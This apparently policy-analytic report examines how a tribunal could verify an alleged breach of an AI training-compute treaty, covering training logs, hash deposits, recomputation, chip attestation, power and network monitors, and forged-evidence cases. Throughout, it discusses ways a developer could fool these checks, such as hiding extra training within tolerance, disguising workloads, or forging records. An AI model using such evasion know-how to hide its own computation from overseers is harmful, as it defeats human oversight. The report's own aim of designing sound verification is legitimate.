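The Krasnoyarsk radar took years to build and stood in one place for the whole dispute, whereas A's training run took 20 days and left the data centre unchanged. Converting the radar would have taken about three years, on the Soviet estimate, but a cluster's operator can switch jobs within minutes. Most importantly, a data centre does not face in any direction. Scher and colleagues note that training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so the wiring may show that a cluster is unsuitable for training. But if the cluster can train, the wiring cannot show whether it was training on X-rays or on novels.

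In this respect a training run is more like the 9M729 tests, because it is over by the time anyone argues about it. But the tribunal is worse off, because a foreign radar can at least track a missile and measure its range. From outside, a satellite or a power meter might show that A's chips were running, but not what the model was learning.

A could also copy the method that Coats described. It could train a medical model with 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP under an exemption, then use 8 × 10^22 FLOP to turn it into a general assistant. The exemption would cover the first run, and the second would be below the post-training ceiling. To prevent this, the exemption should apply to the model rather than the run, and should lapse if A uses the model for another purpose or trains it further for one. The tribunal could then examine what A did with the parameters and ignore what A intended when it started.

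The treaty can also base exemptions on features that inspectors can see, which a data centre itself lacks. An exemption for cars could cover only models trained on driving data whose outputs are steering and braking commands. One for medicine could cover models that read scans or predict the shapes of proteins. Inspectors already see the data and code before a run starts under Article IV, so they could check that it meets these limits. A would be in breach if it added a trillion tokens of general text, whatever its reasons. Safety evaluations need a different condition because they involve dangerous training by design. Inspectors could keep the trained copy in their custody until they had watched it being deleted.

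Rules like these would restrict some legitimate training runs. A medical language model needs general text, so it would lose its exemption and have to stay below 10^24 FLOP like any other model. The ABM Treaty's siting rule had a similar drawback, since the Soviet Union legitimately needed warning of missiles from the north-east and could lawfully get it only by building in the Arctic. The rule on location and orientation still worked well. The Soviet Union defended itself by citing the space-tracking exemption, the only part of the rules that depended on a radar's purpose.

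## Can training logs, checkpoints and cluster records be trusted as evidence?

A tribunal would get most of its information about State A's training run from records that A's own software produced and its staff kept. These records are the best evidence for the 26 per cent utilisation on which A's defence depends, and nobody has a stronger reason than A to alter them.

The tribunal would need to establish whether these records are genuine, meaning that the software wrote them at the time and nobody has altered them since. It would also need to establish whether they are complete and whether they describe the run in dispute. A party could hand over genuine logs of a different, smaller run, or genuine logs of the right run that leave out a week in which the same chips did something else.

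### What a run leaves behind

| Record | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Entries from the job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to tasks | Which chips a task reserved, and for how long | How much arithmetic the chips did, or what the task was (users choose its name) |
| Training log, including the loss curve, which plots the model's prediction error over time | How many tokens the software processed, and how long each step took | Whether the clock was right, or which model the log belongs to |
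| Checkpoints | The parameters at one moment, and so the size of the model | How much computation produced them |
| Code history | Who changed the training program, and when | Which version actually ran |
| Data manifest, a list of the training files | What text the developer planned to use | Whether the developer used all of it, or added more |
| Power records | Whether the machines were busy or idle | What they were computing |
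| Purchase and rental records | A minimum number of chips | Where the chips went and what they did |

Each of these records is fairly easy to forge alone, but much harder to forge consistently with the others. If every step of A's run processed 4 million tokens, A's declared 1.5 trillion tokens took 375,000 steps, and the log has an entry for each. B's figure implies about 583,000 steps in the same 20 days. To hide the difference, A would have to remove some 208,000 entries, renumber the rest, stretch their timing, and make the checkpoints and scheduler entries agree. Real runs also have failures that leave traces in several places. When a chip fails, the log stops, the scheduler starts a new task, the loss curve jumps back to the last checkpoint, and an engineer complains to a colleague.

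Missing records don't by themselves show that a developer broke the rules, because developers routinely delete old checkpoints to save space. A full checkpoint of A's model, including the extra values that the software needs to resume training, takes up about 1.4 terabytes. A treaty would have to specify which records a developer must keep and for how long. Otherwise, a developer that deleted records to hide a prohibited run could claim that it was only saving space.

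### Tying a record to a date and a computation

Researchers have worked out a procedure for checking that records match a real computation. It would work as follows for A's run.

1. *Before the run*, A deposits a hash of its training code and its text with the Technical Body. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The deposit reveals nothing about the contents, but it later proves that A had these exact files on that date.
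2. *During the run*, A saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, say 200 times, and deposits the hash of each one straight away.
3. *After the run*, inspectors pick some of the 200 segments at random. A hands over the checkpoints at the start and end of each chosen segment, with the text in between, and the inspectors check that the files match the deposited hashes.
4. The inspectors load the earlier checkpoint, run the deposited code on the text, and compare their result with the later checkpoint. This is recomputation.

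If the two agree, the declared text and code do lead from one checkpoint to the next, and the amount of computation can be calculated. Here it would be 4.5 × 10^21 FLOP for each segment of 7.5 billion tokens. A hash alone would not show this, because a developer could just as easily deposit the hash of a fake checkpoint.

The two results will almost never agree exactly. Chips round off every sum, and thousands of chips working together add their numbers in a slightly different order each time, so two honest runs drift apart. Inspectors therefore need a tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use this measure:

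error = (distance between the recomputed and the reported checkpoint) ÷ (average distance that the two moved from the starting checkpoint)

Distance is ordinary geometric distance, with each parameter as one coordinate. If the parameters moved 100 units during the segment and the two end points are 2 units apart, the error is 2 per cent. Inspectors can find out how much error is normal by running the same segment several times. If they set the tolerance too low, they will accuse honest developers, but a tolerance that is too high lets a cheat hide extra training. For a tribunal, the experts should fix the tolerance before anybody sees A's result.

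### From proof of learning to proof of training data

The procedure began as "proof of learning", which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to settle ownership disputes. A developer shows that it trained a model by producing checkpoints that a thief would not have. Other researchers soon found ways to fake such proofs. The original scheme also reasonably assumed that a thief would spend less computation than the real training had taken, but a tribunal could not reasonably assume the same of a state.

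Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to treaties. (Chinchilla is a language model whose training took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, somewhat less than A's run.) In his scheme, each chip saves hashes, at random moments, of the parameters it holds in memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, consisting of the data, the settings and the checkpoints. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and demand a transcript that accounts for each hash they find. They then recompute segments of the runs on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, because repeating whole runs would take as much computation as all the original training and expose the developer's secrets.

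Shavit would require every run to start from random parameters that a public formula generates from a short number, so that inspectors can check the starting point and a state can't pass off one long run as several short ones. This would stop A from secretly starting its main run with a model it had already trained. But his sampling calculation covers only runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from before the model crosses the limit is not incriminating. By B's figure, A's run was 1.4 times the limit, so only snapshots from about the last six days would count against it.

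He also suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that cheaters cannot prepare for them. That would work well for an inspectorate, but a tribunal could hardly rule against A based on a test that A was not allowed to examine.

Choi and colleagues then tested a set of such checks. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens, saved 18 checkpoints, and simulated several ways of cheating. One of their tests uses the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just seen. Inspectors can take 1 per cent of the text that a developer claims to have used in a segment of training and see whether the next checkpoint shows this effect, which a made-up checkpoint does not. Their new tests add only about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training, not counting any recomputation.

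This memory test would not help B much. It can reveal that a developer skipped text it claimed to have used, but B suspects A of using *more* text than it declared, and inspectors cannot test a model on text they do not know about. Recomputation is better at detecting undeclared text. When the researchers secretly added 50 per cent more of the same kind of text to one segment, or 5 per cent of a different kind, the recomputed checkpoint was further from the reported one than honest repeats were.

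The difficulty is choosing which segments to recompute. A needed only about 170 billion undeclared tokens to cross the limit. Suppose it put them all into 20 of the 200 segments. Inspectors who recomputed 20 segments at random would have an 89 per cent chance of picking at least one with undeclared tokens. That would take 9 × 10^22 FLOP, or two days on a cluster like A's, and would itself need approval under the MIRI draft. Inspectors could do better by starting with segments where the parameters moved unusually far, which is a sign of extra training. Choi and colleagues also suggest having the developer rerun a segment and save checkpoints at shorter intervals, so that inspectors have less to recompute.

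The researchers acknowledge that their methods are not provably robust and would miss a modest amount of extra text in a few segments. The methods also do not cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training examples and nobody can deposit the text in advance. A's main run would fit the procedure, but its two later rounds might not. A's run was also about 140,000 times as large as their GPT-2 run, though the memory effect became clearer in larger models.

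Later work has found ways to reduce numerical variation. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in 2024, using small models, that a trainer can record how it rounds borderline results, which lets an auditor with a different type of chip reproduce the parameters exactly. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab found that a large model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests. It traced the variation to the way the software groups requests together, and got 1,000 identical answers after changing the software. If the same can be done for training with little extra computation, an auditor could set the tolerance close to zero, and cheats could no longer hide small additions within it.

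No one has published an example of that at the scale of A's run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists as an open problem how to detect code and data designed to fool partial recomputation. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), and MIRI's 2026 summary of their work still treats such facilities as a target for research.

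### A genuine record of one run does not rule out another

Suppose every check succeeds, and after recomputing dozens of segments the inspectors are satisfied that A trained a model of 100 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. They have shown that A did at least this much training, but not that it did no more. Shavit similarly notes that a company could publish hashes of its transcripts without proving that it had no undisclosed models.

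Baker and colleagues split verification into two tasks: checking the uses of computation that a state declares, and checking that there are no others. The second task includes looking for hidden data centres, which records from declared ones cannot rule out. For a known data centre, the usual approach is what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of everything its chips do, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

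A's 2,048 chips provided about 983,000 chip-hours over 20 days. At 26 per cent utilisation, the declared run accounts for all of them. At 40 per cent, it needs only about 631,000, which leaves 352,000 chip-hours, enough for another 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The legal consequence depends on how A used them. If A trained the same model further, that model's total was 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP and A broke the ceiling. If A trained a separate model, neither run exceeded the ceiling, but A still broke the treaty by failing to report a run fifty times the reporting threshold.

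Compute accounting therefore works only if the inspectors know how fast the declared run could have gone. A developer that understates its efficiency gains spare chip-hours that don't appear in the accounts. Estimating the best possible utilisation and the corresponding power draw from a workload and a description of the cluster is another problem that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved.

### Admissibility, weight and custody

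A's logs would be easy to put before an international court. Such courts have almost no rules that exclude evidence, apart from deadlines for submitting it, so the parties argue about how much weight each item deserves. In 1946 the British navy swept mines from Albanian waters without permission. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still relied on what the navy had found. A court would probably also admit logs that a disgruntled engineer had copied or that B's spies had stolen.

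The court explained how it weighs evidence in its 2005 judgment in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. It is cautious about material that a party has prepared specially for the case, and about material from a single source. It prefers evidence that people with direct knowledge produced at the time, and it pays particular attention to admissions against a state's own interest. By these standards, a training log is better evidence than a report that B commissioned afterwards. But A's log, checkpoints and scheduler entries should count as one source unless something outside A's control confirms them. An internal message in which A's chief engineer put utilisation at 38 per cent might outweigh all of these records.

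A tribunal also needs to know who has handled the records, which lawyers call the chain of custody. The Berkeley Protocol, published in 2020 by the University of California, Berkeley and the UN human rights office, gives guidance on handling digital evidence. It covers evidence of atrocities found on the public internet, but most of its advice would suit a data centre. Under the protocol, investigators should record who collected each item, when and how, compute a hash on collection, keep an untouched original, work only on copies, and log every later transfer. At A's data centre, engineers from both states could watch the inspectors copy the disks and each take a copy of the same list of hashes, so that neither state could later accuse the other of changing a file.

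A chain of custody protects records only from the time they are collected. If A's staff had rewritten the logs a month earlier, the inspectors would be preserving forged logs. Depositing hashes during training mostly solves this problem, because the chain then starts while the run is still going on.

### Qatar's 82 documents

Forged evidence has reached international courts. In 1991 Qatar asked the International Court of Justice to rule on the Hawar Islands, which lie just off Qatar's coast but which Bahrain controlled. Qatar's main written argument, in 1996, relied heavily on old letters and similar papers that appeared to show rulers and officials treating the islands as Qatari. In 1997 Bahrain challenged 82 of these as forgeries, arguing that the papers themselves were not genuine and that their contents contradicted known history.

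In March 1998 the court ordered Qatar to report on the authenticity of each of the 82 documents. Qatar's report, six months later, included four expert opinions and conceded that its own experts disagreed about whether the documents were physically genuine. Qatar said it would disregard all of them so that the case could go on. The court recorded this in February 1999 and never decided whether any of the documents were forged. In 2001 it awarded the Hawar Islands to Bahrain on the basis of a 1939 British decision. Yves Fortier, the judge Bahrain had appointed for the case, complained in a separate opinion that the court should have dealt with the affair.

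The court could pass over it because there was plenty of other evidence, much of it in British archives. In a training dispute, by contrast, A holds nearly all the evidence. If A submitted false logs, got caught and withdrew them, the tribunal would have only B's outside estimate, and B would still have to prove its case. A would be no worse off than if it had submitted nothing. A treaty can prevent this by making it a separate duty to deliver authentic records, as the rules did in the following case.

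### The Moscow laboratory

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) suspected that a Moscow laboratory had covered up positive drug tests by Russian athletes. In October 2017 a whistle-blower gave WADA a copy of part of the laboratory's database, covering 2012 to 2015, and WADA wanted the original to compare with it. In September 2018 WADA readmitted the Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) on condition that RUSADA obtain the authentic data by the end of the year. WADA's technicians went to Moscow on 17 December but left without the data because the two sides could not agree on terms. They returned in January 2019 and copied more than 23 terabytes.

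In *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency* (2020), the Court of Arbitration for Sport set out the findings of WADA's investigators and forensic experts from the University of Lausanne. On 17 December, the day the technicians set off, somebody turned the database server's clock back to November 2015 before creating and deleting files, so that the changes would look three years old. The same person or others deleted at least 450 backups, overwrote the free space on the main disk with zeros to destroy traces of earlier files, wiped a second disk, and removed the commands from the server's log.

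In the first nine days of January somebody deleted nearly 20,000 more files and folders. On 8 January somebody set the clock back to May 2015 and replaced the database with an older version. When they tried to restore the correct date, they mixed up the day and the month and set the clock to 1 August 2019, more than six months in the future. On 16 January, while WADA's team was in the laboratory copying data, somebody wiped a disk on another server.

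The database also held staff messages. Three had different text from the whistle-blower's copy, ten did not appear in that copy, and 25 that did were missing from the database. The new text made it look as if the laboratory's former director, who had exposed the doping programme, had been extorting money from athletes. The experts also found signs of forgery that did not depend on the whistle-blower's copy. The altered messages' identification numbers were out of order, and a deleted table that the experts recovered still held the original wording. Where a false message was too long to fit in the space of the one it replaced, the database had stored it in two pieces, which happened with no other message.

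RUSADA accepted that the laboratory's system administrator had carried out most of these operations, but said they were routine maintenance. Russian experts said the backups were deleted to free disk space, but the disk was about 93 per cent empty. A technical report submitted by RUSADA found no sign that the databases were unstable. The administrator fell ill just before the hearing, and RUSADA offered no medical evidence. The arbitrators gave his written statement very little weight because nobody could cross-examine him. Messages from the whistle-blower's copy were found in the deleted space of the laboratory's disks, and RUSADA's own forensic expert could not explain how they got there unless they were genuine.

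In October 2019 the Russian side handed over more data that appeared to support its account. WADA's experts concluded that someone had altered this data too, days before delivery, and RUSADA did not rely on it.

The arbitrators found that RUSADA had failed to procure authentic data. The rules required proof only on the balance of probabilities, but the arbitrators added that the evidence also met the stricter ordinary standard of Swiss law. They did not have to decide who had changed the data, because the rules made RUSADA responsible even for the actions of public authorities. The Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld WADA's claim only in part and limited its orders to two years. RUSADA (2021) called the findings on manipulation "flawed and one-sided" but did not challenge the award.

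The case is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on digital records, but it may overstate how well forensic experts can detect tampering, because a more careful forgery might never have come to light. The people in Moscow were working in a hurry on a system they had not designed for forgery, whereas a state that planned to cheat on a training limit could set up its record-keeping before the run began. WADA also relied heavily on the copy from 2017, both to know where to look and to support the charges about the other 35 messages. A tribunal cannot count on a whistle-blower to supply such a copy, but hashes deposited during training would serve the same purpose without revealing A's secrets.

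### Records that would settle the 26 per cent

In the worked case, the most useful record is how long each step took. A step of 4 million tokens would take about 4.6 seconds on A's figures, 4.1 at the treaty limit and 3.0 on B's figure of 40 per cent.

The tribunal would want to confirm those times without trusting A's clock. Every morning during the run, the Technical Body could send A a random number that determines the order of that day's text. A could not begin the day's training before the number arrived, and could not deposit the hash of the resulting checkpoint until it had finished. Inspectors could then recompute a few segments to confirm that A trained on about 75 billion tokens that day.

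They would still not know that the run took all day. At 40 per cent utilisation, A could have trained on 75 billion tokens in about 15 hours and used the chips for something else until the next morning. A speed test on A's cluster would show how fast the deposited code runs, but A might have used a faster version that produces the same parameters within the tolerance, so recomputation cannot show how long the original run took. Records signed by the chips might show this. Without such records, the engineering team's ordinary paperwork becomes important.

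Before a run of this size, engineers normally test several configurations and record the speed of each. If A's tests had reached 40 per cent two weeks earlier, A would have to explain why it then trained at 26. If the best test reached 27, and the code history showed a month of failed attempts to fix a slow network, B's assumption would look wrong. Training at 26 per cent instead of 40 also used about 352,000 more chip-hours, worth roughly $700,000 to $1 million at rental prices, so somebody at A should have complained about it in writing. The scheduler entries for all 2,048 chips should show no other large task during the 20 days.

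A determined state could fake these records too, but it would have to start before the run and have a whole team write each other misleading notes for weeks. If the deposited hashes, a speed test and the tuning notes all indicated 26 per cent, the tribunal should accept A's total of 9 × 10^23. To reach the limit, A would have had to train 11 per cent faster, and a difference that large would be visible in the step times.

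## What can chips and outside monitors prove about a training run?

State A's staff produced every record behind its figure of 26 per cent utilisation, so a tribunal would want at least one measurement that they could not have altered. The chips might supply it by signing reports about themselves, or inspectors might attach their own instruments to the data centre. Much of the research on such monitors is about how to tell whether a cluster is training at all. State A admits that its cluster was training, but the two states disagree about how fast it ran and for how long.

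### A report that the chip signs

Attestation lets a chip identify itself and its software to somebody who does not trust its owner. It works in four steps.

1. *A key.* The manufacturer puts a secret number, the private key, into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only the private key can make a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.
2. *A measurement.* When the chip starts, a small fixed program computes the hash of the firmware, the chip's basic software. With a feature called secure boot, the chip also refuses to run firmware that the manufacturer has not approved.
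3. *A report.* The inspectors' computer, known as the verifier, sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number, its own identity and the hash. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot send an old report again.
4. *A check.* The verifier compares the signature with the certificate, and the hash with a list of approved firmware.

A valid signature proves that something holding the chip's key made the report after the verifier sent the number. If the chip works as designed, the signature also proves which firmware the chip had loaded. It does not prove what the chip then computed, or that no other chips were working in the same building. With 2,048 valid reports, B could prove that A had at least 2,048 genuine H100s, which A does not dispute.

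Chips can also sign measurements. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* reported in late 2026 that NVIDIA was requiring specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to install a service called Fleet Intelligence. It collects each chip's power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs the data using the chip's certificate and sends it to NVIDIA's own verifier. The signature protects a reading from later alteration, but if A's chips signed the misleading utilisation figure of 95 per cent, the figure would still be useless for counting operations.

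Certificates for whole tasks would help more. Baker and colleagues outline a scheme in which chips would sign a statement that a particular model came from particular code and data. Secure boot might also prevent an operator from omitting certificates, which would show that the declared run was the only one. Only a limited version of these certificates exists, and it doesn't cover everything a chip does. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to evade all these technical methods, on-chip and off-chip, until research advances substantially.

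### Chip registers and location checks

A chip register lists each chip's serial number, owner and site. Owners report every transfer, and inspectors check a sample of the entries against the machines. In the worked case, the register would establish the number of chips, which is one factor in the hardware method. If A's site had held 2,300 chips instead of 2,048, the same 26 per cent would put A over the limit.

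Registers depend on paperwork, which smugglers falsify. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with shipping documents for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

A location check tests the paperwork by timing signals between the chip and several servers in known places. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The chip can seem farther away than it is because of congestion, but never nearer. Each timing therefore places the chip within a circle around a server, and the overlap of the circles gives its rough position. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked* doubted that NVIDIA's version could locate a chip more precisely than by country.

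Finding a chip on a network does not establish its physical location. An Israeli security firm used NVIDIA's monitoring software to identify 32 of the company's B300 chips, which the United States bars from export to China, inside the network of state-owned China Telecom. The firm could not tell where the chips were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

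Even a perfect register of chips and their locations would not show how the chips are used. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) make this point in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* to explain why regulators also need to know what the chips are doing.

### Timing the steps from outside

A network tap is a device on the cable between two servers that copies some of the data passing through. Baker and colleagues propose that taps log a random sample and that a trusted computer compare it with the traffic the declared work should produce. Inspectors can learn little from a tap about work that stays inside one server, but A's run could not have fit on one. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, and training A's model takes more than twice that. The servers therefore had to exchange data throughout the run and combine their adjustments to the parameters at the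 end of every step.

Power use follows a similar rhythm, because chips draw more power while they compute and less while they exchange adjustments. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) wrote software, described in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, that looks for this cycle in the readings of a single facility-wide meter and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. The meter must take at least two readings a second.

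The power rhythm meant to reveal hidden training could also help settle A's utilisation. If each step of 4 million tokens produced one power cycle, inspectors could count the cycles over the 20 days and compare the total with the 375,000 steps in A's account and the 583,000 in B's. The limit is about 417,000 steps. The cycles would also show whether A trained round the clock, which recomputation cannot show.

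Nobody has tried this on a real cluster. Kimpson and colleagues used only simulated power data, and their software searched for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it would have missed A's 4.6-second steps. They note that an inspector can search for slower cycles by analysing longer stretches of data. The inspector would also need longer stretches to distinguish 4.6-second steps from the 4.1-second steps that correspond to the limit.

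Heat is less informative. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, but the cooling system smooths out changes that last only seconds. A satellite with a thermal camera might detect that a large data centre is busy. But A's chips would draw about 1.4 megawatts, and heat from the other machines at a large site could easily mask theirs.

### What total energy can exclude

It might seem simpler to measure the electricity that A's chips used and calculate how many operations it paid for. The relation is:

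energy = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

An energy meter measures only the total energy a training run uses. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the values it multiplies, all of which the operator controls, so the same total energy can correspond to very different amounts of computation.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a power record could not rule out, as a share of the machine's maximum. They measured NVIDIA's older A100 chips and assumed a perfect meter. If the same shares held for A's cluster, whose maximum for the 20 days is 3.5 × 10^24, the results would be as follows.

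| What the inspectors have | Share of the maximum | Hidden operations on A's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Power record only, worst case | 1.16 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Power record only, shown to be achievable | at least 0.41 | at least 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Power record with the strictest extra conditions, including rerunning the declared work | 0.059 | 2.1 × 10^23 |

The worst case exceeds the machine's maximum because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. A is only 10^23 operations below the limit, or about 3% of the machine's maximum. Even under the strictest conditions, A's total could be as high as 1.1 × 10^24. An energy meter could therefore help expose a run several times over the limit, but it could not show that A stayed within it. Counting the steps is more promising because it does not depend on how much energy each operation takes.

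### Telling training from inference

B's case might depend on whether the chips were training on a given day. At B's own figure of 40 per cent utilisation, A would have stayed just under the limit if it had trained for 14 days and spent the other six answering users' questions.

Training updates the model's parameters at the end of each step, which inference never does. The update mostly involves moving data in and out of memory, so power use briefly falls. In a large training run, this drop happens on all the chips at about the same time. Inference has no such shared pattern, because users' requests start and finish at different moments.

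Number formats are an unreliable sign of whether chips are training a model or running inference. Training once tended to use more precise formats, but Scher and Thiergart point out that developers have trained large models in 8 bits. A device that detected changes to a model's parameters in memory would give much more direct evidence of training, and they estimated that it was less than three years away.

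In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Studies that appeared between June and November of that year report some. Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' built-in counters, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar readings once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around one chip's power cables and sorted five-second recordings into training, inference and other work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to test a method described by Scher and Thiergart, in which inspectors record the permitted work on the operator's own chips, then flag anything that looks different.

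| Method | Tested on | Success | Errors on other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | found 98.9% of training | called 3.06% training |
| Probe, three categories (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 930 recordings on one chip | 97% in the right category | included in the other 3% |
| Probe, permitted work only (Kimpson) | 23.4 hours on one chip | flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of training | flagged 0.6% of periods of answering and 0.1% of idle periods |
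| Facility meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | simulations | found at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples | 1%, set in advance |

Detection falls when the operator disguises the work. On the hardest disguised workloads, the counters' accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent.

If A's six days of inference were real and the counters misclassified 3.06 per cent of that time as training, they would add about four and a half hours to the 14 days, less than the six and a half hours B would need to prove a breach. The error rate is therefore just low enough for the worked case, provided it holds on A's cluster.

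A detector's accuracy may not hold on the accused state's machines. Kimpson applied two detectors published by Gargiulo and Kulp to his own recordings from the same type of chip. The detector hardened against disguises classified all the legitimate processing of users' prompts as training. The other misclassified only 2.4 per cent of it but completely missed the best-hidden training run. A tribunal should therefore ask for error rates measured on the accused state's own machines, doing the work the state says they were doing.

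Small error rates also produce many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 monitored tasks is hidden training. With the counters' error rates, there would be about 31 false alarms for each correct one. Kimpson's monitor, which requires several suspicious periods in a row, raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, separate monitors on A's 2,048 chips would raise more than 110,000 in 20 days. However, one false alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. Inspectors could also ignore alarms from isolated chips, since a large training run would set off hundreds at once. Longer observation reduces false alarms too. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the facility meter's day-long test raised only three.

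An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm was on almost continuously during undeclared work unrelated to AI. The monitor also flagged a program that did all the computation of training but discarded every change to the parameters, which would probably not be a training run under the MIRI draft. Kimpson compares an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. The facility meter has a similar weakness, because ordinary batch processing, servers that only read prompts, and the chips' own power controls can produce a rhythm like that of training.

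### Schemes on paper and on trial

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors for things like power. The other three rely on people: whistle-blowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to verify compliance without the others. The human layers are the closest to ready, although whistle-blowing works only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to report it.

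In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers can easily spread training across many small data centres. One of their schemes would install purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and set up a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the evidence without revealing either side's secrets. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

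Trials in 2026 were much smaller than A's cluster. The start-up Lucid Computing is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes its failures as well as its successes. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps and recomputation on a single rack of H200 chips. Amodo builds such equipment, so it has an interest in making the equipment look promising. It also hosted the H200s for both probe studies, and a tribunal should want those studies repeated elsewhere before relying on their figures.

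Until the technology is ready, inspectors can do part of the work by hand. They can count the chips, trace the cables, seal the cabinets and watch engineers load the code that A deposited. They could also bring a portable power probe on unannounced visits and time a few hundred steps. If they measured steps of about 4.6 seconds on all of ten visits, that would be good evidence for A, though most of the 20 days would remain unobserved. Human inspectors would also learn more about a laboratory than a sealed device would.

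### Who made the chip?

Attestation depends on trusting the manufacturer, which issues the certificates and normally approves the firmware. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing keys could certify a fake chip or approve firmware that reported false figures. NVIDIA is an American company, so if B were the United States, A would have to trust evidence that depended on a company from its accuser's country.

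China has already objected to this kind of dependence. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip sold to Chinese customers. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips. It also claimed, citing unnamed American experts, that NVIDIA's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors, and its chief security officer wrote that there was no such thing as a good secret backdoor.

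The statement gave no technical proof of a backdoor, but the concern about tracking was reasonable. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill requiring location checks on advanced AI chips, according to El Español. NVIDIA's location service was at first optional software, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported. By late 2026 NVIDIA had made it compulsory for some foreign customers, and CafeF reported that US export officials could use the results. A hidden way to switch the chips off would matter much more than tracking, because the MIRI draft would require A to declare the site of its cluster anyway.

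A tribunal can use evidence from the other side's equipment, but should consider whom it favours. If B's industry made the chips and their reports clear A, the tribunal can give them considerable weight, since B would have no reason to falsify reports in A's favour. If the reports show a breach, the tribunal should look for confirmation from equipment that B's industry does not control. The same reasoning applies in reverse if A makes its own chips. NVIDIA is separate from the US government and could lose its foreign customers over a forgery, but a government may be able to compel a company on its own territory.

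To reduce the problem before any dispute, the treaty could have inspectors record each chip's public key when they register it, so that nobody could later substitute a newly certified fake. The Technical Body could also run its own verifier instead of relying on NVIDIA's. Neither measure would expose a flaw designed into the chip, and replacing chips is expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that four million H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

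That is a strong argument for outside instruments. Both states would use the same simple, published design, and each could take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions. A power probe is much easier to check than an H100, which has 80 billion transistors. A could also limit what the instruments transmit, so that they could not be used for spying.

### When two monitors count as one

If one monitor gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases and another in 3 per cent, both will do so in only 0.03 per cent of cases, provided their errors are independent. A chip's power counter and a probe on its cable measure much the same current, so an innocent task whose power use rises and falls as it does in training could mislead both. Attestation, signed temperature readings and a location check all depend on the same manufacturer's keys, so the tribunal should treat them as a single source.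 It should also treat A's own logs and checkpoints as a single source.

A network tap, a power meter and an engineer's testimony are much less likely to be wrong for the same reason. But estimates based on good instruments can still rest on the same assumption. In A's case, the tap and the meter would both time the steps, but neither would measure how many tokens each step processed. If each step processed 6.2 million tokens instead of 4 million, A's total would equal B's 1.4 × 10^24, and both instruments would still record 375,000 steps of 4.6 seconds. The inspectors would have to recompute some segments to detect the difference.

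## When may a tribunal presume a violation?

The tribunal still has to rule if State A's records can't show how fast its chips ran and no outside instrument timed them. Normally State B would lose, because the party that alleges a fact has to prove it. A presumption can change this, because it requires the tribunal to treat one fact as proved once someone has proved another that is easier to prove.

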